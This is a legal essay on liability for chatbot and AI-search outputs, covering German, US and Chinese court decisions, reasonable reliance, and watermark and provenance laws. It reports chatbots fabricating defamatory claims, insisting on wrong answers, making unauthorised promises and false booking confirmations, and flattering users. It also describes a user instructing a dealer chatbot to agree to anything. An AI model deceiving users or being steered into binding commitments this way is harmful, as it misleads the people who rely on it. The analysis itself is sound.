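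In September 2025, according to Vetrugno, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable under competition law for an AI overview. Vetrugno sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as converging, and concludes that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too strong given the Berlin decision, but it fairly describes what the three losing defendants had in common.

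The appeals may not settle the matter soon. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision appears to have followed yet. The Munich and Berlin cases are interim proceedings, which in Germany cannot go beyond the higher regional courts. The Hamm case was a full trial, and the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Germany's most authoritative ruling on AI answers may therefore come from a dispute over what a clinic's chatbot said about its own company, and leave the harder question about search summaries open.

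### Whether the brand made a difference

Taking the name away from the output is a useful test of how much it contributed.

| Case | Main reason the company was responsible | Likely result without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's post (Hamburg) | xAI presented the post on an account it ran | The same, if xAI still ran the account |
| Clinic chatbot (Hamm) | The clinic used and controlled the chatbot | The same |
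| AI Overview (Munich) | Google's system composed the claims, and Google controlled it | The same |

The brand name comes closest to mattering in the Hamburg case, because whether a company has adopted a statement as its own depends on how the statement appears to readers. Readers saw "Grok" at the top of the account, and the court noted that the chatbot presented its answers as fact-based. But xAI's own name was not the reason for the ruling. If X users had copied the answer into their own posts with the Grok logo attached, the logo would have been just as visible, but xAI would not have presented those copies on its account.

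In the Hamm case, the clinic would still have been using the chatbot to answer patients if the chat window had carried no logo. Putting the vendor's name at the top would not have released the clinic from liability either, because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot on its website. The Munich judges did not give Google's logo as a reason for their ruling.

The Berlin court discussed logos in connection with *Louboutin*, a 2022 CJEU ruling about shoes that other sellers offered on Amazon. Under that ruling, a marketplace may itself be using a trademark if an ordinary user connects the mark with the marketplace's own services. The factors include whether the marketplace puts its logo on all the offers, mixes them with its own, and stores and ships the goods. Google's name on the search page did not create such a connection, because users expect a search engine to show them other companies'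 products.

In the Munich case, Google both composed and presented the summaries. Those roles would be split if a small search company licensed Google's summaries and displayed them under its own logo, with no mention of Google. The Hamburg reasoning would support holding the small company responsible because it presented the text. The Munich reasoning would support holding Google responsible because it composed the claims and controlled the algorithms, and perhaps also the small company because it offered the feature. A court might hold both responsible. The logo would be the best evidence of who presented the summary, but it would not show who composed it.

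### American law: publication, malice and Section 230

The closest American counterpart is a defamation claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had committed sexual assaults and had a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements were true. All 22 appeared after Google had merged Bard, its earlier chatbot, into Gemini. Starbuck's 2023 complaints about Bard serve only as background, although *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the case as being about Bard.

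In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss a defamation claim over AI outputs. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to allege that anyone else received the statements, that Google had the necessary state of mind, or that he suffered any damage. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. The judge therefore did not have to decide whose words the outputs were, and she expressly took no position on whether such a claim can succeed.

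The ruling depends heavily on Delaware's rules, under which a claim survives if it could possibly succeed. To show that other people had seen the statements, Starbuck cited, among other evidence, an answer from the AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is strong, since a chatbot that makes up criminal records can as easily make up audience figures, but the judge left it for the evidence stage.

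Unlike the German claimants, Starbuck must also prove "actual malice", because the parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that he is a public figure. Actual malice means that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Starbuck has to show this state of mind in the people at Google who were responsible for the publication, not in the company as a whole.

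Even if a court treats an AI answer as the company's own words, a public figure may lose because nobody at the company had thought about the sentence. Complaints to the company can supply the missing evidence. Starbuck sent Google's legal department two letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared, and alleges that the department did nothing. Notice determines when a duty to act begins in the German search cases, while in Starbuck's case it helps to prove what people at Google knew.

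Google cited *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer. That court ruled after the evidence stage, where the plaintiff had presented nothing to show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Judge Adams distinguished the case because Starbuck's claim had not reached that stage. The *Walters* ruling did not depend on whether the words were OpenAI's own, either.

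Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could have directly raised the question of whether an AI answer is the company's own words, but Google did not rely on it in its motion against Starbuck. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A review site is therefore normally safe if a guest posts a false review, even after a complaint, so the American rule is more generous to sites than the German one.

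In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the case, law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-host explain why they think the statute does not protect AI-generated content. The basic argument is that, under the definition, a company whose model composes a new sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it, so the sentence did not come only from somebody else.

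The argument that an AI answer is the company's own words is strongest for invented claims. Older cases give defendants some help with summaries. In *Batzel v. Smith*, the Ninth Circuit held that choosing an email for publication and lightly editing it did not make a website operator its author. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google when a search preview ran two unrelated court records together, so that a man's name appeared beside a reference to a child sex offence. Google's software had created a false impression, but only by cutting and displaying existing text.

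An AI summary that attributes one company's misconduct to another does something similar in complete sentences. The Munich court's comparison with the sources would also be a sensible way to decide what Section 230 protects. There is a reasonable case for protection if a linked page makes the claim and the summary reports it accurately, but if none of the linked pages makes it, it is hard to identify another provider as the source.

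### Whose promise the Harbour assistant made

If the Harbour hotel were in Germany, the refund promise would be the hotel's own conduct under the Hamm reasoning, because the hotel chose to answer guests through the assistant and could change the assistant's instructions. It would not matter that a vendor had built the assistant or that the hotel's documents were correct. The result would be the same if the chat window did not show the hotel's name.

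The traveller would still need grounds to claim money, because the three German courts only ordered companies to stop making statements and compensated nobody who had believed them. Since 2022 the German unfair competition statute has allowed consumers to claim damages if a misleading practice led them into a transaction they would not otherwise have made, but only if the business acted deliberately or carelessly. The Hamm court's alternative reasoning is useful on the question of carelessness. A question about cancelling is at least as predictable for a hotel as a question about qualifications is for a clinic, so a hotel that never tested the answer would struggle to show that it had taken care.

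The chain's position depends on who runs the website. If the local hotel does, the chain has published nothing, so a test about content on a company's own pages does not apply to it, and the traveller would have to rely on agency law. If every Harbour hotel has a page on the chain's central site, a reasonable guest might well think the chain stands behind an assistant called "Harbour". The name would then be one sign of adoption among others, like the chef's hat on the recipe photographs, and it would count for more if the chain also checked the assistant's answers.

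The hotel resembles all three defendants more closely than the developer does, because it offered the assistant to guests and decided what it was for. The developer's model did compose the sentence about refunds, and the Munich judges attached importance to influence over the algorithms. But none of the three courts had to divide responsibility between a company that made a model and another that offered it to customers. Google and xAI each did both, and in Hamm nobody sued the vendor.

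In the United States, the hotel might argue under Section 230 that the answer came from "another" provider, the developer, which Google could not argue. This argument would probably fail if the hotel had supplied the documents and instructions the assistant used, because the hotel would then be partly responsible for developing the answer. The traveller could also sue on the promise itself. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a claim that a company had broken its own promise, because the claim did not treat the company as the publisher of somebody else's content.

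The traveller who got the refund policy from a general AI search engine is worse off. Under the Munich approach the invented policy is the search company's own statement, but under the Berlin approach it may be only a search result. Even under the Munich approach, the 600 dollars would be hard to recover. The publishers sued over damage to their reputation, whereas the traveller lost money by relying on the invented policy and has no contract that would make the search company responsible for a hotel's refund terms.

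## Reasonable reliance: disclaimers, coaxed promises and official chatbots

Even if a court treats an AI answer as the company's own statement, the person who acted on it usually has to show reasonable reliance, meaning a sensible person in the same position would have trusted the answer. The loss usually comes when someone books, buys or pays because of the answer, and courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a decision the customer should not have made.

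Reasonable reliance takes a different form in each kind of claim. In negligent misrepresentation it is a separate element, which the Air Canada passenger had to prove. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the business authorised the act, and a contract requires an offer that a reasonable person would take seriously. In defamation, courts ask whether a reasonable reader, rather than the person suing, would have taken the words as fact. The main exceptions are German orders to stop a false statement, which require no proof that anybody acted on it, and European product liability, under which a company is liable for a faulty kettle that carries its name even if the buyer never noticed the name.

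A familiar name can make reliance more reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on what the customer asked, what warnings they saw, how they obtained the answer and who runs the chatbot.

### Promises outside the chatbot's job

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese user surnamed Liang who asked a general-purpose AI app about a university in June 2025, for a sibling applying to college. The app gave wrong information about a campus. When Liang objected, it insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars) if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after Liang showed it the university's admissions information. It also suggested a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

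News of the ruling spread in January 2026, though the court had announced it on 29 December. Neither side appealed. The judgment was still not public in February, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), so what outsiders know comes from the court's announcement and press reports. The fullest account, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), from a legal newspaper in the same province, gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

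1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise itself or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
3. Neither general social understanding nor business practice gave Liang reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

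The first reason is weaker than it seems, because Air Canada's chatbot was not a legal person either and the airline still had to pay. The other three matter more because they concern what the company had done to make the promise believable.

Liang also claimed compensation for the wrong information itself. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It reasoned that such an app has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, that the company has limited ability to foresee or control them, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. Because Liang's alleged loss was purely financial, it did not by itself make the company's conduct wrongful, and he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care.

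The court said a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more accurate. It found no fault because the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering.

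Liang also offered no proof of loss. He argued that the wrong answer had made him miss a chance to apply and incur extra costs, but the court found that it had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. Liang already believed the app was wrong about the campus when it made its promise.

The ruling that standing notices were enough is open to question. According to the newspaper, the duty to warn includes an immediate, explicit warning when major interests are at stake. Choosing a university is a major decision, and a standing notice on a welcome page is not an immediate warning. CTILS describes the duty more narrowly, as covering professional questions about personal or property safety, which would explain why the notices were enough.

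The chatbots' different purposes explain the contrast with the Air Canada decision more easily than any difference between Chinese and Canadian law does. An airline has a rule on bereavement refunds and puts a chatbot on its website partly to tell customers such rules, so a customer can sensibly assume that the chatbot is reporting something the airline has already decided. The Chinese company offered conversation about every subject, and Liang had no reason to think it had decided to pay 100,000 yuan to anyone who found a mistake in its app's answers. Liang could tell from the company's name whose tool had produced the promise, but not that the company itself had promised anything. If Liang had asked the app how to get a refund on a paid subscription to it, the case would have been much closer to Air Canada's.

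*部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) describes a more recent incident that falls between the two. In May 2026 a diner in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to reserve a table. The app confirmed the booking, gave the time and number of guests, and told the diner to mention the reservation on arrival. The restaurant did not accept bookings from the app, and the app's customer service admitted that the app had no way to pass them on. Software often books tables, and the provider knew better than the diner whether its app could. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in the article, argues that a platform cannot use "hallucination" as an excuse if it has induced unreasonable reliance. "Unreasonable" is a slightly awkward word here, because reliance that a company deliberately encourages will often be reasonable.

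### Warnings that answers may be wrong

The best-known case in which warnings helped an AI company is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more questions, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The accusation was made up. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and never published the accusation.

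Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, one of which was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The judge asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have thought. According to extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings. ChatGPT had also told him that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed.

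The other two grounds would have decided the case even if OpenAI had given no warnings. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up, but the judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Lawyers disagree about how far the first ground extends. Benesch, a law firm, reads the ruling as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer in effect refuted the idea that a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's statements as fact. Goldman's blog points out that, on this reading, a disclaimer would make nearly all such lawsuits pointless. AEI, a think tank, sees a benefit in this because it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. A narrower reading, tied to Riehl's circumstances,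 fits the judge's words better. Riehl was an experienced journalist who had caught the chatbot inventing things before, and he received a specific notice that it could not read the document he was asking about, which was far more informative than a standing line about possible mistakes. Most users have no such experience, and few receive such a notice.

Two German courts rejected similar arguments in May 2026. In the Hamm case, the cosmetic clinic argued that its chatbot's false answer about the doctors' qualifications could not have influenced patients, because everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes and patients would also read the doctors' profiles. The court held that there is no such general awareness, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The judges thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because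 they regard machines as less prone to error. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected patients to distrust it.

In the Munich case, Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. LG München I replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The court extended it to the AI overview, which contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check every source.

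| | Georgia | Hamm | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Damages for defamation | An order to stop misleading patients | An order to stop damaging a business's reputation |
| What the company relied on | Repeated warnings and a notice that ChatGPT could not open the document | General knowledge that chatbots make mistakes | The links, and general knowledge that AI makes mistakes |
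| Whose understanding counted | A reasonable reader in the journalist's position | An average prospective patient | An average search user |

The first row of the table shows why customers can draw only limited conclusions from the German decisions. A court that only orders a company to stop making a false statement does not have to consider whether a particular reader was careless. If a patient had seen a clear warning, ignored it and then sued for the price of a treatment, the Hamm judges might have been less sympathetic.

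The judges' view of what people believe is also open to challenge, since neither court cited a survey. In an article about the Hangzhou ruling, a judge of that court urged the public to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, and not yet as a reliable authority. This was advice, while the Hamm judges were describing how people actually behave. If both are right, people rely on AI more than they should, and a court must decide whether the customer or the company bears the resulting loss.

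A company that offers its chatbot as the place to ask questions is in a weak position to argue that no sensible person would believe the answers. Hinojosa makes the same objection to boilerplate disclaimers on official customer service channels. A notice that any answer may be wrong also doesn't help a customer identify which one is. The customer can check every answer, which means the chatbot saves no time, or trust the plausible ones, as most people will.

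A more specific warning deserves more weight. If a chatbot answers a question about refunds and adds, directly below, that the booking terms decide the matter, and shows the relevant clause, the customer can check the answer in a few seconds. Some legal systems also limit the effect of notices. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for instance, an unfair notice does not bind a consumer, so a trader that disclaims liability for carelessness may still be liable.

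Warnings may also become less effective over time. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects people to treat AI answers as authoritative more often, despite disclaimers, as the systems become more accurate and familiar. Users of a chatbot that is right 99 times out of 100 have good reason to trust it the one time it is wrong. Better models may therefore lead to fewer claims but make the remaining ones stronger.

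### Promises that customers talk a chatbot into making

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried out the ChatGPT-based assistant on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer. He instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by saying that it was a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that costs more than 50,000 dollars, and the assistant accepted. Bakke posted the exchange online but did not get the car.

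The second example comes from a single anonymous post on a Reddit legal advice forum in February 2026, about a small UK business whose chatbot had given a customer an 80% discount. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep raising it, until it produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Neither this dispute nor Bakke's appears to have reached a court.

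Two established contract rules would probably protect both businesses. Under the first, an offer counts only if a reasonable person would take it seriously. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a New York federal judge rejected a claim to a Harrier fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial had shown as a prize for seven million "Pepsi points". She held that no reasonable viewer would have thought the company was offering a military aircraft. An offer of a one-dollar Tahoe is in the same category, particularly when the buyer has dictated the seller's words.

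Under the second rule, a party who knows that the other side is mistaken about the terms cannot hold the other side to those terms. In 2003 a Singapore website listed laser printers at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. Singapore's courts refused to enforce the orders because the buyers had known that the price was an error.

This rule is harder to apply when software makes the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's Singapore cryptocurrency exchange cut its pricing program off from market data. B2C2's trading program then sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Since no human had known about the trades as they happened, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known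 and intended when writing the program. The programmer had not set those prices in order to exploit a mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The difficulty in *Quoine* mostly disappears with a coaxed chatbot, because the customer is a person. Bakke knew what he was doing at the time. But the ruling contains a second problem for businesses. The majority thought that the traders who lost money had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades, and only a mistake about the terms would have helped them. A car dealer whose chatbot agrees to sell a Tahoe for a dollar has also misjudged how its software would behave. The first rule is therefore the safer defence, because it requires only that the customer could not reasonably have thought the dealer meant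 the offer.

The 80% discount is a closer case than the Tahoe. Shops do sometimes sell old stock at 80% off, and people don't generally think it dishonest to haggle with a human sales assistant for an hour. If the assistant has apparent authority to give discounts and agrees to one, the shop normally has to honour it. But this customer's claim is weaker, because someone who has pushed a program from a small discount to an enormous one has good reason to suspect that the program has failed rather than that the owner has become more generous. The customer had a further warning before paying the deposit, when the code was rejected.

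The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is liable for a false answer that a user provokes with a slanted question, because the questions to the clinic's chatbot were neutral. Courts will have to settle this before long, since language models tend to agree with their users and honest customers often ask for confirmation. A hotel guest who asks "I can cancel until the day before, can't I?" is asking a leading question, but a perfectly normal one, and it would be unfair to treat that guest like Bakke. A fairer test would be whether the customer was trying to find out the company's terms or to make the chatbot produce different ones.

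### Government chatbots

In the United States, governments may be the brand owners least bound by AI answers that carry their name, even though a government's name would seem to be the best reason to trust an answer, especially one about its own rules.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local representatives told farmers in Idaho that it would cover spring wheat sown on land where their winter wheat had failed. A published regulation excluded such crops, and when drought destroyed most of the wheat, the insurer refused to pay. The Supreme Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed they were insured and assumed that a private insurer might have had to pay them. But the majority ruled against them, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has gone beyond the authority the law allows. Justice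 Jackson dissented, saying that a farmer who tried to read all the published federal regulations would never have time to plant a crop.

The Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule, he took on extra work, and he lost six months of pension worth 3,993 dollars. The Court held that he could not recover it, because under the Constitution only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. If wrong advice could create a right to payment, officials could commit public money by mistake, without Congress's approval. The Court also feared that liability would lead agencies to give the public less information.

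These reasons apply equally to software because they do not depend on whether the adviser is a person. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on an official city website. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The page warned that answers might be wrong, yet the chatbot told a Markup journalist that people could use it for professional business advice.

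*Merrill* and *Richmond* concern the federal government, but New York's courts are also strict. In a 1988 case, *Parkview Associates v. City of New York*, the city had mistakenly issued a permit for a tower that broke its zoning rules. The state's highest court held that the city could still enforce the rules, and the developer eventually had to remove the top twelve storeys. A café owner who followed the chatbot's advice and kept staff tips would therefore almost certainly have to repay them. This seems right, since the money belonged to the workers and they should not lose it because of the city's mistake.

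The café owner's reliance might still help against punishment, because reasonable reliance on the government works better as a defence than as a ground for demanding money. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after the officials questioning them had indicated that they were entitled to refuse. By the same reasoning, a city would have difficulty defending a fine against a business that had followed the advice of the city's chatbot.

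The fear that liability would make agencies stop giving advice is a weaker argument for chatbots than for staff. An official who answers hundreds of questions a day will make some mistakes, but a city can test one chatbot on the questions that employers and landlords are most likely to ask, and can correct a wrong answer for everyone at once. One wrong answer can also reach thousands of businesses. Legislators have good reason to compensate people who follow an official chatbot's advice in good faith, but the Supreme Court's rulings leave that decision to them.

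### What the Harbour traveller could reasonably believe

The Harbour traveller is in a better position than Liang or Bakke because the traveller asked the hotel's own assistant a neutral question about the hotel's own terms, and many hotels do offer refunds up to the day of arrival. If the assistant had also promised 10,000 dollars for a wrong answer, the traveller could not expect a court to enforce that promise, but the ordinary answer about refunds would be no less believable.

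A warning at the bottom of the chat window that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't help the hotel much. It would be no more specific than the general knowledge that failed to protect the cosmetic clinic, and the hotel had put the assistant there to answer such questions. The hotel's best argument is the booking page. If the words "non-refundable" appeared in large type beside the payment button, the traveller saw the contradiction just before paying and could have asked again. The Air Canada passenger would have had to follow a link to find the contradiction, so if the hotel's rule was behind a link headed "rate details", the traveller's case would be about as strong as the passenger's.

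Where courts can reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness, a traveller who overlooked a fairly clear notice might recover part of the 600 dollars. A traveller who noticed the words "non-refundable" and then pressed the assistant until it agreed to a refund would probably recover nothing.

Suppose the traveller also asked the city's official visitor chatbot about the hotel tax, and it wrongly said that the city refunds the tax on cancelled stays. The traveller may reasonably have trusted the city's seal more than the hotel's logo. But if the law provides for no such refund, an American court would be very unlikely to order the city to pay one.

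## Watermarks and provenance labels

Watermarks and provenance labels can stay with a picture that somebody downloads and posts elsewhere, unlike a logo above a chat window. A watermark is part of the picture or text itself. A provenance label is a notice or signed metadata recording which tool or company made or edited a file, and it is often stored in the file. Most of these marks identify an AI tool. How reasonable it is to infer that the tool's maker also approves the content depends on how the mark works, why the company applied it and how people usually interpret such marks.

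### What the marks record

The simplest mark is a visible logo in the corner of an image or video. It shows only what its designer drew, usually a company or product name, and is unsigned. Anyone can crop it out or paste it onto another picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, treats visible watermarks as ineffective in the age of deep learning. An image model can also add another firm's watermark to an image, unwanted, as Stable Diffusion did with Getty's.

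Google's SynthID hides the mark instead. For pictures it works in four steps:

1. An image generator finishes a picture.
2. A second program, the encoder, alters the pixels slightly, in a pattern people should not be able to see.
3. Somebody who later wants to check the picture runs a decoder, which scores how strongly the pattern is present.
4. The decoder can also read a payload, a string of ones and zeros hidden in the same pattern.

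By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. The version it offers to partners can hide 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. This payload helps distinguish the models that use SynthID, and when outside companies use it as a service, the payload also has to distinguish those customers.

The value of a watermark match depends on Google keeping control of the encoder, because the picture is not cryptographically signed. Gowal and colleagues expect attackers to try both to remove the watermark and to forge it, for instance to attribute an incriminating picture to someone else, and they accept that perfect security is impossible. One defence they suggest is a database of generated images, so that a picture has to match a stored record as well as carry the right payload.

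The decoder can also mistake unmarked pictures for marked ones. In their benchmark, the researchers set the threshold so that this would happen to one unmarked picture in a thousand. At that setting, a scan of a million unmarked photographs would flag about a thousand. These errors are a serious problem for a platform that checks every upload, but they matter little to a court examining one picture that other evidence already links to a company.

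Content Credentials work differently again. They are signed metadata, meaning information stored alongside the picture in the same file. The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program writes statements about the file, such as when it was created, what edits it has had and whether AI was involved.
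2. It calculates a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the picture.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. A viewing program later checks the signature, looks the signer up on a list of trusted ones, and tests whether the picture still matches the hash.

The signer is usually the company that supplied the camera or program, not the person who used it. According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the system has focused on the identity of machines and software since version 2.0. The specification separates "created" statements, which the signer makes, from "gathered" ones, which it passes on. If a hotel typed the caption "sea-view suite" and the image tool stored it as a gathered statement, the tool's maker would not be vouching that the suite has a sea view.

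A valid signature shows that the record is intact and that a recognised signer produced it. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". A technical standard is unlikely to come closer to disclaiming endorsement, but few people who see the label will read that statement.

The logo beside a credential may not be the signer's choice. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, requires a viewing program that shows a signer's logo to look for one first in the signer's certificate, but if there is none, the program may use a logo from another source. A reader could therefore see a company's logo next to a picture because the maker of the viewing program put it there. In an apparent authority case, that logo would not be the company's own manifestation.

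A company or person who wants to stand behind a picture can add a second signature to the tool's. Under the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to C2PA, readers should generally take that signature to reflect the named person's or organisation's "authorization of or active participation in" producing the content. The draft gives the example of a sneaker brand facing fraudulent advertisements, whose agency signs the genuine campaign in the brand's name. The tool's signature alone does not show who takes accountability for the content, and slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) place the tool beside the named person or organisation with the question "Who is taking accountability?"

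Content Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include the metadata, and anyone can strip it from a file, so C2PA recommends backing it up with a hidden watermark or a searchable fingerprint that leads back to the record. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content carrying standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the signals. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concluded that the C2PA specifications fail to meet their own security goals and advised against relying on them yet for legal evidence.

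A missing mark is very weak evidence that a company's tool did not make a picture. A mark is better evidence that the tool did, but a court would want to know what kind of mark it was and who could have copied it.

### Laws that require a mark

Companies used to choose whether to mark AI output, but several large jurisdictions now require it. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms the 2 August date, although the headline of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) is a day early.

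According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Act requires two disclosures, one hidden and one visible. The hidden one must, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, convey the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date when it created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. Users can choose whether to include the visible one, which must identify the content as AI-generated but need not name the provider. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their own marks. From 1 January 2027, platforms that host AI systems for others to use may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the disclosures.

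According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the Act's definition of a provider includes companies whose systems generate text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio. TechInformed adds that lawmakers are already considering changes to several of the requirements.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code for meeting these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories agree to combine signed metadata with hidden watermarks. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026),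 Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance, so companies that do not sign will probably still measure themselves against it.

China acted first, with its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata with the provider's name or a code for it. If a user asks, the provider can supply a version without the visible label, as long as its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

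| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Does it cover text? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the hidden mark identify the provider? | Yes, where feasible and reasonable | No, only that the content is artificial | Yes, by name or code |

A European who wants to sue over a picture may learn from a detector that it is synthetic but not whose tool made it, unless the provider has chosen to disclose its name.

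Text watermarks are harder to check. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) sorts the public claims about them by the evidence that would settle each one. Google and Anthropic have assured users that readers cannot notice the watermark. Outsiders cannot verify whether such a watermark also encodes information that identifies the user unless they are given access for an audit. A company that promises its watermark does not identify users also gives up part of the traceability that would help an injured person.

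One rule in Article 50 links labels directly to responsibility. A business that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The label on such text is therefore closer to the opposite of an endorsement, since the publisher may be using it because nobody has checked the text.

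### Whether a compulsory mark can endorse anything

The hidden disclosure that California requires in AI outputs works much like a car's number plate. It helps people trace an output to its source, but it does not guarantee the output's quality.

Apparent authority and adoption both depend on what a company has chosen to present to the public, and a company that names itself in a file because a statute requires it has little choice. The mark also goes on good and bad outputs alike. A certifier's stamp on organic food signals approval because the certifier refuses some farms. By contrast, Google's encoder marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, and nobody could have approved ten billion pictures and video frames individually.

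Developers refuse some requests, and an image tool may be supposed to block faked pictures of real people. A reader who sees the tool's mark on a picture might reasonably infer that the picture passed the developer's filters and that the developer was content to release it. But passing the filters shows only that the picture broke no rule they could detect, and it could still be inaccurate.

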